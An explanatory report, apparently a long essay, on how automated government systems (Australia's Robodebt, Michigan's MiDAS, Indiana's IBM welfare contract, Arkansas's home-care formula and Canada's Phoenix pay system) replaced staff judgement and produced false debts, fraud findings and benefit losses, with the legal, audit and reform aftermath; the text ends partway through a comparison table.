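When the new approach began in July 2015, officers still handled the cases because the online platform wasn't ready. If a recipient didn't respond, officers could raise a debt from the tax figure alone. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, worried that the process could not find all the information she needed to investigate a mismatch. In early 2016 she raised this with her supervisor and the compliance help desk, and then with her director and assistant director. *Frank and fearless advice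 in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) quotes her complaint that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists".

In January 2017, after weeks of bad press, the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, told staff by email that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor knew from her own work that this was wrong. She wrote to Campbell that there had been "a very dramatic change" in the previous 18 months and that Campbell was being misled. The Canberra Times reports that senior officials then met Taylor and assured her they were considering her suggestions. She retired that July, convinced nothing would change. The Commission found that Campbell had failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

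Taylor easily put what she knew into words, and her warnings reached the top of the department, but other warnings did not get that far. In 2014 Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, had reservations about putting the plan forward before anyone had tested it with policy staff, lawyers or outside groups. A colleague shared her reservations but felt pressed for time. After the 2015 pilot, officials drafted a brief for Campbell on the results, but a general manager decided not to send it. The Commission could not tell whether Campbell had heard the results orally or not at all.

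It is less certain how many staff saw the problem at the time. The Commission did not assume that the employees who gave evidence were typical. Melissa Donnelly, who leads the public service union, told The Canberra Times that every frontline worker she had spoken to thought it was "obvious from day one" that the system would fail. She said this after the system had publicly failed, so hindsight may have affected the workers' memories.

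The idea had also come from inside the compliance branch. Two of its managers, Britton and Ryman, told the Commission that averaging had "always been used" to calculate debts. Officers had used the calculation, but the managers left out the conditions that had made it reliable. Those conditions were documented, and a branch memo of June 2014 acknowledged that the plan would need averaging in more circumstances than departmental policy allowed. In January 2017, when an acting secretary wanted to know whether averaging was legal, officials repeatedly assured him that it was a longstanding practice, which helped to protect the scheme.

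### Legal advice that officials set aside

Human Services paid the benefits, but a separate Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law. In late 2014 its in-house lawyers advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Around the same time David Mason, an acting director at Social Services, called the proposal "flawed" because the law required officials to assess income for each fortnight. A minute sent to ministers in February 2015 still mentioned that the plan would need a change in the law.

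The version of the proposal that reached Cabinet in March left out averaging. It stated that legislation was unnecessary and that the department would assess income as before. Campbell called the failure to correct this an oversight, but the Royal Commission concluded that she knew it was misleading and stayed silent.

In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether the scheme was legal. Officials at Social Services first withheld the 2014 advice, then handed it over, falsely claiming that Human Services had since changed the process to meet their concerns. The Ombudsman examined the system's business rules and reported in April that they accurately reflected the law. Ministers cited that finding for the next two years.

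Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, set aside debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. Human Services did not appeal. It recalculated those debts as the tribunal directed but kept using averages in other cases, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish these decisions. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services draft advice that the method was not permissible. The department paid the firm but never had the draft finalised.

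It took two lawsuits to end this. Lawyers preparing the government's defence sought advice from the Solicitor-General, who wrote in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government announced in November that it would stop relying on averaging alone, nearly five years after the first legal advice.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) considered whether six people had acted corruptly. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officers while the 2015 Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. There was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence against either of them. The report found that the other four, including Campbell and Scott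 Morrison, the minister in 2015, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

### How far lost knowledge explains the failure

If the department had interviewed Taylor and her colleagues in 2014 and put everything they knew into a manual, it would probably have made little difference. The projected savings depended on handling most cases online without officers, so the department was trying to avoid the work the manual would have described, such as ringing employers.

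Keeping people involved didn't prevent the errors either. Officers ran the first version in 2015, and the department's use of averaging rose dramatically because they were following the new rule. In early 2017 the minister, Alan Tudge, had a manual step added before the system could average anyone's income. Over the following three financial years, the department still used averaging for between 52% and 66% of the debts it calculated. Officers no longer had the discretion to insist on better evidence, and more knowledge wouldn't have changed that.

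The missing checks explain why a bad rule did so much damage. Under the old process, an officer had to check each file and could discover that someone's job had ended in December. Robodebt could make the same mistake thousands of times a week, and nobody would find out unless the recipient proved it. Inexperience later made things worse. When the online system failed, the department brought in many short-term and agency workers to handle enquiries, and some staff told the Commission they lacked adequate training.

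But the department didn't need tacit knowledge to see that the scheme was unlawful, or that someone who works for half a year doesn't earn the same amount every fortnight. Pressure to find savings better explains why the scheme persisted. Andrew Podger, a former public service commissioner, argued in a report for the Royal Commission that officials had become too responsive to the government of the day. He told The Canberra Times that department heads, who now serve five-year terms, can't be sure how ministers will receive frank advice.

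An AI agent might have helped with contacting employers. This is expensive when officers do it by phone, and an agent that could email every employer and read the replies would weaken the argument for skipping it. But if the agent were instructed to average income whenever a recipient failed to reply, it would produce the same false debts.

### What the scheme cost

The government budgeted for Robodebt to save $4.77 billion over its lifetime. According to the Attorney-General's Department, it saved an estimated $406 million and cost $971 million to run, suspend and wind back, a net loss of $565 million. The government also refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. It settled a class action in November 2020, and in September 2025 agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) puts the number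 of people affected at half a million.

These sums leave out most of the harm. People told the Commission about the stress of having to prove their innocence, and some first heard of their debt from a debt collector. The mothers of two young men who had died by suicide gave evidence. The Commission was confident that there had been other such deaths. Services Australia, which replaced Human Services, could not provide a figure, and Holmes accepted that a reliable one would be hard to gather.

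### The reforms and where they stand

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. People would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain in plain language how their systems worked, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. A new or existing body would audit such systems for fairness and usability. The Commission also wanted Services Australia to consult frontline staff while designing new programmes and to respond to their feedback. It recommended more social workers, more face-to-face help, and time on the front line for senior executives.

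Publishing the rules would have made averaging much harder to hide from Cabinet and the public. It would not have been enough on its own, since the Ombudsman looked at the rules and still approved them. Consulting frontline staff would not have been enough either, because Taylor's managers heard her warning and did nothing. Both measures would work better if somebody outside the department could act on a warning.

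The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations in November 2023, some only in principle. It has completed several of those meant to prevent concealment. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that changes to the budget process and to how agencies answer the Ombudsman are in place. Services Australia has committed to seeking frontline staff's experience and using it in its designs, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

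The framework for automated decisions has moved more slowly. The government consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025. Pollock (2026) reports in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* that in July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing the framework. In September an independent MP, Kate Chaney, introduced a bill to carry out both of the Commission's recommendations on automation. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) describes the bill's requirements for transparency, human oversight and rights of review. The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still consulting on its own safeguards, according to an article on Chaney's website (2026).

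Agencies have not waited for the framework. In June 2026 UTS criticised a bill that would allow automated decisions with few safeguards in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. Kate Chaney's *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026) claims that new tools in the scheme and in aged care give people little capacity to override the computer. Chaney is campaigning to change the law, so this is one side's description. If it is accurate, an assessor who recognises an exception case may be no more able to correct it than Taylor was.

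## MiDAS: automatic findings of unemployment fraud

Like Robodebt, the system run by Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency demanded money from people, but it also accused them of fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) replaced a 30-year-old mainframe in October 2013 at a cost of $47 million and handled all types of unemployment claims. Until August 2015, it could also find a claimant guilty of fraud, impose a fine and start collecting the money without anyone opening the claimant's file.

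The state had reasons to look harder for fraud. Carr explains in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after the recession. Michigan's Auditor General had also found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

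### From a mismatch to a garnished wage

Much of what is known about the process comes from a lawsuit by five claimants, *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in a 2020 ruling on a preliminary motion, so the facts had not been tested at trial. One of the claimants, Khadija Cole, received benefits from March to June 2014.

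MiDAS compared what claimants reported with what their employers reported, and in Cole's case it found a mismatch in her earnings for 13 weeks. Either side can cause a mismatch. Amanda Balma, a nursing assistant, lost her job when she became pregnant and could no longer lift patients. Her employer encouraged her to claim benefits but told the agency she was on a leave of absence, because it hoped to rehire her. MiDAS treated the difference as fraud by Balma, and she owed over $20,000. An adjudicator would have called the employer and asked what it meant by "leave". Balma's story comes from a 2015 memo to the U.S. Department of Labor by Luke Shaefer and Steve Gray of the University of Michigan, which Gerdes (2016) reprints in *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*. Gray ran a project that represented claimants, so the memo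 is written from their side.

The agency then had to work out how much Cole had earned each week. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency often spread the total evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with yearly totals. It concluded that Cole had earned $733.45 in each of the 13 weeks and that it had overpaid her $362 each time. An adjudicator who saw 13 identical figures would have asked for payslips, or asked the employer which weeks she had worked. The consultancy CSG had proposed averaging for cases where the employer did not reply and the claimant had no credible earnings information.

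In February 2015, more than seven months after Cole's last week on benefits, MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. Its two questions were whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, yes or no, and why she had thought she was entitled to benefits, with a list of answers to tick. According to Shaefer and Gray, "I was legally entitled to benefits" was not on the list. The form did not state which job or weeks were in doubt, or warn that the agency would treat silence as fraud. An adjudicator would have named the employer, the dates and the amounts, and asked what had happened.

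Claimants had 10 days to answer the questionnaire online or 14 on paper. Cole did not answer, and two weeks after it was sent, MiDAS found that she had committed fraud. She testified that she never received it. An adjudicator would first have tried to find out whether the claimant had seen the questions, by phoning or trying another address. Claimants who answered and denied any intention to deceive still got a fraud finding if they ticked certain boxes, such as one saying they needed the money, even though people who need money can also misread forms.

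The largest gap in the process was its handling of intent, which fraud requires. A claimant who reports the wrong figure by mistake may have to repay the difference but has not committed fraud. The District Court found that MiDAS had no programming that could distinguish mistakes from fraud. An adjudicator would have looked at whether Cole had reported her wages correctly in other weeks, whether she had tried to correct the error, and how she had understood the question.

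Asking about intent doesn't always favour the claimant. Gerdes describes the trial of Barrid Green, who certified that he was not working while he had a part-time job with the City of Grand Rapids. Green told the judge that someone at the agency had instructed him to leave the job out. The judge didn't believe him, partly because he hadn't mentioned this when the agency first asked about the payments, and ruled that he had obtained the benefits by fraud.

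The penalty for an overpayment of $500 or more was four times the amount, so MiDAS added $18,824 to Cole's $4,706. People the agency had found to have committed fraud could not apply for the hardship waiver available to other poor claimants. If they didn't appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then intercepted their tax refunds. If that didn't cover the debt, the agency took part of their wages. Cole testified that she first learned of the finding from a bill in the summer of 2016.

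Kristen Mendyk, another of the five, had moved, and the agency's letters went to her old address. From late 2014, several came back as undeliverable. The agency nevertheless took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages between May 2014 and July 2016. Since the agency knew where she worked, an official could have found her through her employer.

Both women later admitted fraud in settlements with the agency during bankruptcy, so they may not have been innocent. But the state usually offered to cut the penalty from 400% to 100% in such settlements, which gave people a strong incentive to sign whether or not they had committed fraud.

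### Fewer staff and unreadable records

Before MiDAS, the agency's notices gave claimants specific facts and its procedure required human discretion, according to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. CSG had studied how staff used that discretion and advised the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the consequences "too punitive" for claimants.

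Staff may have been reluctant because they knew, from talking to hundreds of claimants, that most wrong answers were mistakes. Or they may have been letting people off a penalty that the legislature had chosen, which was not their decision to make. CSG does not seem to have tested which explanation was right, for example by rechecking a sample of the cases that staff had let go.

CSG suggested that an examiner review each of the computer's decisions. An examiner who disagreed with the system would need a manager's approval, which made it easier to agree. But the state's request for bids, which CSG helped to prepare, required software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention".

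The agency lost staff at around the same time, apparently a third or more, according to *Employers*, an article that the employers' association SBAM published shortly before the launch. Automation is one possible reason. Another is that new claims fell by 60% between 2009 and 2014 as the recession ended. But the work that needed judgement did not shrink with them. According to Shaefer and Gray's figures, the agency made about 590,000 eligibility decisions in 2014, twice as many as the year before, even though new claims fell by 9%. It established more than five times the usual number of fraud cases.

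MiDAS also lacked documents that the agency already had. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press article, describes cases reporters found in appeal decisions and internal records. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, had correctly told the agency that he quit his job in August 2013, two months before the launch. MiDAS accused him of fraud anyway, and at his hearing the agency's representative conceded that he had not committed fraud. Nathan Gazza faxed in his form, but faxes went into a separate archive that MiDAS could not read, so his information was never processed.

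An examiner who knew about the archive could have checked it before concluding that Gazza had not replied. For older cases, checking the archive might not have helped. CSG reported in May 2014 that the source documents for earnings cases imported from the mainframe were often no longer available. The agency would neither confirm nor deny that the import had gone wrong.

### How many findings were wrong

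The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later rechecked its fraud findings in stages. It first reviewed about 22,400 cases that the computer had decided alone, and Michigan Public's *State review* reported that 93% of the findings were wrong. The agency then reviewed cases in which staff had played some part. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim results, and *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017) gives the final totals for people who had not appealed.

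| Stage | Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review, 2016 | Computer alone | About 22,400 | 93% |
| Interim, May 2017 | Computer with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 (47.5%) |
| Final, August 2017 | Computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final, August 2017 | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added up. The final count of computer decisions is far higher than the number in the first review, so the agency must have added cases or divided the groups differently. People often quote the 93% without its denominator. For example, *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) applies it to all of the nearly 40,000 people accused.

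A reversed fraud finding did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said that in most of the final reversals, people had received benefits they should not have had, but had not intended fraud.

In 72% of the 6,872 interim reversals, or about 4,950 cases, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter. The U.S. Department of Labor had since disallowed this, so the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often reluctant to do. Some of these claimants may have hidden their wages, but the agency could not show it. In another 15%, roughly 1,000 cases, reviewers reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, the information had arrived after the decision and nobody had gone back to it.

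### Did the staff make a difference?

Having a person involved probably explains part of the fall from 93% to 47.5%, but nobody assigned cases to staff at random. If the agency's staff mostly saw cases in which the claimant had replied or the evidence was stronger, their findings would have held up better regardless of what the staff did.

The reported error rates could differ this much even if staff made no difference. In a hypothetical example, 95% of findings against people who never replied are wrong, as are 40% of findings against people who did, whether the computer or staff decided. If non-repliers made up 96% of the computer's cases but only 14% of the staff's, the error rates would be about 93% for the computer and 48% for staff, almost exactly those the agency reported. The true proportions are probably less extreme, but these can't be ruled out from the published figures. If staff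 received the more difficult cases, however, the comparison understates how much they helped.

The meaning of "some staff involvement" is also unclear. An employee opened each of Mendyk's fraud cases, but the log shows that the system moved them from pending to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. A witness for the agency nevertheless thought an examiner had made the decisions.

Even when staff made the decisions, they had to use the same rules as the computer. Michelle Davison's file has employees' names beside almost every step. The agency sent her questionnaire to an old address, and a later notice to that address was returned. In December 2014 she phoned to give her new address, but the agency did not resend the questionnaire, and in January it issued another fraud finding. She won a late appeal in 2017. Any experienced adjudicator could have seen the problem, but the rules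 treated a missing reply as fraud, whatever the reason for it.

The 47.5% error rate comes from people working inside a process that had already averaged the wages and written the questions, so it doesn't show how often experienced adjudicators err when they are free to investigate. The error rate of the same people on the same cases under the old procedure is unknown.

### Why appeals did not stop it sooner

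Appeals should have exposed a system that was wrong this often, because claimants who reached a judge usually won. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* reports that, according to a February 2016 audit by the Auditor General, judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them and reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest. Judges also upheld only 21% of the agency's appealed decisions that did not involve fraud, so managers may have got used to losing.

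But few cases were appealed. The agency resolved 4,955 fraud cases from this period through appeals and reviewed 62,784 that nobody had appealed, so the share appealed was about 7%.

Many people didn't know there was anything to appeal. The agency usually accused them months or years after their benefits had ended, when they had no reason to check an online account. Those who did open the notice read that their "actions" had misled the agency, with no explanation of which actions. MiDAS sent two different notices with the same title and form number, and neither mentioned that a claimant with a good reason could appeal after the 30 days. One woman in Shaefer and Gray's memo received 20 decisions about the same issue and had to protest each one separately. People accused of fraud also couldn't get the state's free help with hearings.

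The Auditor General's second audit, in April 2016, examined 60 of the 60,324 findings the agency had issued between October 2013 and March 2015. In 46 of these, involving 22 claimants, the claimants had not replied, and the auditors thought the agency could have tried harder to reach them. Those 22 people owed $184,795 in penalties. Yet the audit, which Gerdes quotes, accepted that the agency's attempts to obtain information had met state and federal requirements, so a manager checking compliance would have found nothing wrong.

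According to SBAM, the agency's final review overturned 43,928 of the 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, or 70%. Managers could have mistaken the low number of appeals for acceptance, since there were 6.4 appeals for every 100 decisions in 2014, compared with an average of 8.4 over the previous two decades. They could also have discounted reports that judges were throwing out nearly every fraud case by wrongly assuming that only the wrongly accused appealed.

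Appeals were also slow. In the year to March 2015, pending appeals had been waiting 78 days on average, the longest in the country, and the backlog passed 26,000 cases that April. Each judge could correct only the case in front of him. On 29 April 2014, Judge Winston Wheaton blamed Kester's fraud finding on "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system", but the system went on making automatic findings for another 15 months. Rechecking a sample of a few hundred unappealed cases by hand in the first weeks would have revealed the problem far sooner than the hearings did.

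### Shut-off, settlements and a new system

Employees helped to end the automatic findings by alerting the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, that the system was finding fraud too often. She had the findings switched off in August 2015. This was a better outcome than Colleen Taylor got at Centrelink, though it came nearly two years after the launch. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had earlier recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". He was a defendant in the case when he testified.

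In September 2015 the Department of Labor told Moffet-Massey that every fraud finding needed a complete investigation and that an automated system could not make such a finding. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. The department formally found a violation in November. The District Court later pointed out that Michigan's own law already required the agency to designate "representatives" to examine claims and determine the facts.

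The agency settled one federal lawsuit in early 2017. The agreement codified the practices it had adopted after the shut-off, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The state also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. After the final review, the agency began refunding more than $20.8 million. A separate class action ended in January 2024 with a $20 million settlement to compensate about 3,000 people for the consequences of the accusations. According to Carr, some had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

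MiDAS continued to process claims for another eleven years, with people making the fraud decisions. Its replacement, MiUI, went live on 9 November 2026. Briscoe (2026) reports in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* that the state wants to automate standard procedures so that staff can focus more on complex claims. The agency closed its offices and phone lines for a week while staff moved current and historical records into the new system (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon*). It is too early to tell whether those records transferred more successfully than Kester's did in 2013.

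## Indiana, Arkansas and Canada: three other ways to lose staff knowledge

Robodebt and MiDAS both skipped questions that officials used to ask before they raised a debt. Agencies can lose staff knowledge in other ways. Indiana's welfare agency kept most of its staff working but stopped giving each family its own caseworker. Arkansas kept its nurses but no longer let them decide how much home care a person received. Canada's government replaced 1,200 pay advisers with fewer than half as many before the software meant to do their work was ready.

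### Indiana: call centres instead of a family's own caseworker

Before 2007, each family on benefits in Indiana had a caseworker who interviewed them, recorded changes in their circumstances, answered their questions and usually had their paper file to hand (*Perdue v. Murphy*, Court of Appeals of Indiana, 2010). The caseworker could remember that a client was deaf, or that her employer always took three weeks to sign a wage form, even if nobody had written it down.

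The arrangement had faults. In one case, a caseworker and members of a church defrauded the state of $62,000. Governor Mitch Daniels called the arrangement "America's worst welfare system", according to the Indiana Supreme Court's ruling in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016). That was probably unfair, since the state made fewer errors in food benefits than neighbouring Ohio and Michigan (Wu and Meyer, *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, 2023). But Zach Main, who ran the agency's family division, had a good point when he told Government Technology that clients lost out if their caseworker didn't know about a programme.

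In December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM. People would apply online or by phone, clerks would scan their documents, and staff anywhere in the state would work through tasks from a computerised queue. About 1,500 of the agency's 2,200 employees transferred to the contractors and presumably took much of their knowledge of the rules with them, but they no longer knew the families. Clients spoke to a different operator each time they called, and many operators had too little training.

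Documents went missing. Wu and Meyer cite a 2018 book by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, which puts the number of unprocessed documents at about 11,000 in December 2007 and nearly 283,000 by early 2009. The Court of Appeals of Indiana gives a milder estimate, that 1.2% of documents remained unindexed, meaning nobody had matched them to a case. A single missing document could be enough for a denial, whereas a caseworker with the file on her desk could have looked for the missing page. If an applicant sends ten documents and each has a 1.2% chance of going missing, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.988¹⁰, or about 11%.

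The agency instead sent letters, some of which gave the reason for a denial as "failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility", without naming the document. The agency knew that Sheila Perdue had a hearing impairment, and anyone who had met her would have seen that a telephone interview was a mistake. The agency's system scheduled one anyway, and she lost her benefits for failing to cooperate.

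Perdue and other claimants sued. In *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), the Indiana Supreme Court held that the letters were unconstitutional because they left out the facts behind each decision. It also held that Perdue was entitled to reasonable help with her application, though not necessarily from a caseworker. The ruling therefore did not require Indiana to give people an official who knew their case.

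### Measuring what Indiana's families lost

IBM's system reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties before the state halted the expansion. Twelve counties switched in October 2007, 27 in March 2008 and 20 in May 2008. Wu and Meyer compared enrolment in these counties with that in the others, using records on nearly 3 million people linked to their tax data. They left out the two most populous counties, which had never switched and were too different from the rest for a fair comparison.

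The method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. Suppose a recession raises the number of people on food benefits from 1,000 to 1,200 in an ordinary county, but only from 1,000 to 1,020 in an IBM county. The IBM county then has 15% fewer recipients than it would otherwise have had, even though its count rose. This reasoning holds only if the two groups of counties would have followed the same trend without IBM. They had done so for food benefits over the previous 18 years.

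Wu and Meyer found that enrolment dropped in all three programmes they studied. The last two columns of the table are averages over the three years after the switch.

| Programme | Usual time between renewals | Enrolment after one year | Change in monthly exit rate | Change among people already on all three programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash aid for families (TANF) | 6 months | −24% | +1.05 points | −11.5% |
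| Food benefits (SNAP) | 6 to 12 months | −15% | +0.74 points | −4.2% |
| Health insurance (Medicaid) | 12 months | −4% | +0.04 points (not significant) | −0.02% (not significant) |

The last column is the most revealing because it compares programmes for the same people using the same call centres. They were far more likely to lose cash aid, which they had to renew most often, than health insurance. Wu and Meyer conclude that the burden of renewing explains most of the difference between programmes. Medicaid applicants may also have had help from hospitals and clinics, which have a reason to get uninsured patients covered.

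People who left food benefits in the IBM counties had 7.9% lower past incomes than leavers elsewhere and were 5.1% more likely to be disabled. The system deterred better-off applicants, so new entrants were also poorer than before. Overpayments of food benefits in Indiana fell sharply compared with the country as a whole, so some of the deterred applicants were probably ineligible. The drop in overpayments was a gain, although the data cover the whole state and can't separate IBM's counties from the others.

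Wu and Meyer tested several other explanations. Leaving out the 26 counties with severe flooding in 2008 made little difference, and unemployment had followed similar paths in both groups. Enrolment in Social Security and Medicare, which IBM did not handle, barely changed. But enrolment in Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled, fell by 2% to 3%, even though IBM did not handle that either. Wu and Meyer suggest that caseworkers may have been telling clients about other programmes, something the designers of a task queue could easily overlook.

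The estimates are less certain than they look in the table. IBM switched whole regions at once, and when Wu and Meyer allowed for this, the Medicaid result was no longer statistically significant and the other two were only weakly significant.

According to the Indiana Supreme Court, both sides saw problems in the first twelve counties immediately, but the state approved the next group anyway. In May 2008 the agency's head told legislators that it was serving more people, and faster, than ever before. It may well have been serving more people, since the recession was pushing up the number of clients. That October, the director of the family division gave IBM mostly nines and tens out of ten. In March 2009 a new agency head sent IBM a list of 36 problems, and the federal Medicaid agency then warned that Indiana was breaking federal regulations. The state cancelled the contract that autumn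 and returned eligibility decisions to local offices, where clients could meet staff again.

The state and IBM sued each other. The first trial judge blamed both and wrote that "neither party deserves to win this case", as Governing reported. The Indiana Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that IBM had materially breached the contract. The trial court then awarded the state $128 million and credited IBM with about $49.5 million for fees and equipment, according to the Supreme Court's 2019 ruling. Four years after the system closed, Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower in the counties that had used it.

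### Arkansas: a formula sets the hours

Arkansas pays for attendants to help elderly and disabled people with tasks such as dressing and bathing, so they can stay at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In January 2016 the state merged two programmes into one, called ARChoices, and began sorting people into "resource utilization groups" with a formula based on their diagnoses and their answers to a questionnaire. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* describes these changes. Two people with identical answers might still differ in ways a nurse could see, such as having a bathroom too narrow for a wheelchair, but nurses no longer had the discretion to add hours for such differences.

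The new programme also lowered the maximum hours of care. The old programmes allowed up to 48 hours a week for elderly people and 56 for younger ones, while the new one limited most people to fewer than 40, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Someone on the old maximum of 56 hours would usually lose more than 16 of them, or 29%, even if the formula assessed her perfectly. She would have lost the same hours if the state had kept the nurses and told them to stay under 40, so this part of the cut didn't result from losing the nurses' knowledge.

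People who sued the state said their hours had fallen by 43% on average, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented them, says in *ARChoices* that about 100 people sought its help in a year, and that most had been getting at least 40 hours and had lost 20% to 60% of them. These figures don't show the typical effect on the roughly 8,000 recipients, because people who gained hours had no reason to seek legal help. The department could have shown that effect by publishing everyone's hours before and after, but Legal Aid says the department provided no data on who had gained or lost hours.

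Some of the cuts were mistakes. The journalist Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the state's software vendor had used a version of the formula that ignored problems with diabetes. The vendor had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. A nurse would be unlikely to forget that cerebral palsy affects how much help someone needs. But the nurses didn't know how the 16-page formula worked, so they couldn't tell an error from a harsh but intended result. According to Legal Aid, the director of the responsible division and senior staff testified that they didn't understand the formula either and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

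The state argued that the old system was open to favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Recipients replied that there was little evidence of this, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. Two nurses may well have given the same person different hours. The state could have checked by sending a second nurse to a sample of homes. If the nurses disagreed widely, a recipient's hours would have depended on which nurse visited, and the formula would at least have treated similar cases alike once somebody fixed the code.

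In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the formula, but only because the department had not given adequate public notice of the change. The state still had its nurses, but it could not lawfully go back to relying on their judgement. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports an email in which a federal official told the state that it could not use "nurse discretion" to allocate hours, because the federal Medicaid agency had approved an objective tool and would not approve a subjective one.

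The department then brought the formula back through an emergency rule, and Griffen held it in contempt for doing so. The state's Supreme Court overturned that finding in 2019. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the department had not shown that it even asked federal officials about another method, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order*.

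In 2023 the department agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a lawsuit over improper cuts and terminations of in-home care, and promised changes to prevent more (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care*, 2023). A similar lawsuit under way in Nebraska challenges an algorithm that cuts home care for people with developmental disabilities (National Health Law Program, *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services*).

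### Canada: the advisers left before the software worked

Phoenix, the pay system for Canada's federal employees, went live in two stages in February and April 2016. It had to pay about 290,000 people under more than 80,000 pay rules. Before then, departments employed their own pay advisers, who worked out what people should receive in cases such as parental leave or a month spent doing a more senior colleague's job. An adviser who had looked after the same coast guard crews for ten years would know which allowances they got and which forms their managers always sent in late.

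From 2012 the government moved this work for 46 departments and agencies to a new centre in Miramichi, a small city in New Brunswick. The Auditor General of Canada's 2018 report, *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System*, found that 460 advisers and 90 support staff there replaced about 1,200 advisers. The government expected to save about $70 million a year. Few experienced advisers moved to Miramichi, so many of the centre's staff were new to the job and to the departments they served.

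The software was not ready to make up for this. IBM, which was building the system, said in 2012 that it would cost $274 million. The officials in charge had $155 million, and they reduced the project's scope to fit that budget instead of asking for more money. They removed or postponed some functions, including the processing of retroactive pay, and cancelled a pilot that would have tried the system in one department first. Several departments raised serious concerns shortly before the launch. The Auditor General called the project an "incomprehensible failure" of management and oversight.

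By the end of June 2017, the pay centre had about 494,500 outstanding requests from more than 150,000 employees. The Auditor General's 2017 report, *Phoenix Pay Problems*, found that the government owed $228 million to underpaid employees and had overpaid others by $295 million. In a sample of employees, 62% had received the wrong pay at least once in the previous financial year. Goss Gilroy, a consultancy the government hired to draw lessons from the project, concluded the same year that managers had underestimated how complex the change was.

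The timing of the advisers' departure caused much of the damage. If the 1,200 advisers had stayed for another year, they could have corrected many of the errors by hand, and the developers could have used a list of those corrections to see what the software was getting wrong. This would not have rescued the project, though, because the software couldn't process retroactive pay. Staff would still have had to do that work every time, and the planned savings depended on not employing them.

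The government later reopened regional pay offices and more than doubled its pay staff, although new advisers took time to learn the work. In 2025 The Canadian Press reported that the government planned to use an AI "virtual assistant" on the backlog. It would take over repetitive steps in pay cases, and advisers would still check the results. The government also chose a commercial product, Dayforce, to replace Phoenix. Using software to draft calculations for experienced advisers is much safer than using it as Phoenix was used, provided the advisers have time to check the drafts and know what the answers should look like.

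### The five systems compared

| System | Knowledge lost or overruled | What replaced it | An early warning | What ended or changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | When a yearly wage total can't be trusted | Averaging and an online form | Officials and in-house lawyers, 2014 | Lawsuits and the Solicitor-General's advice |
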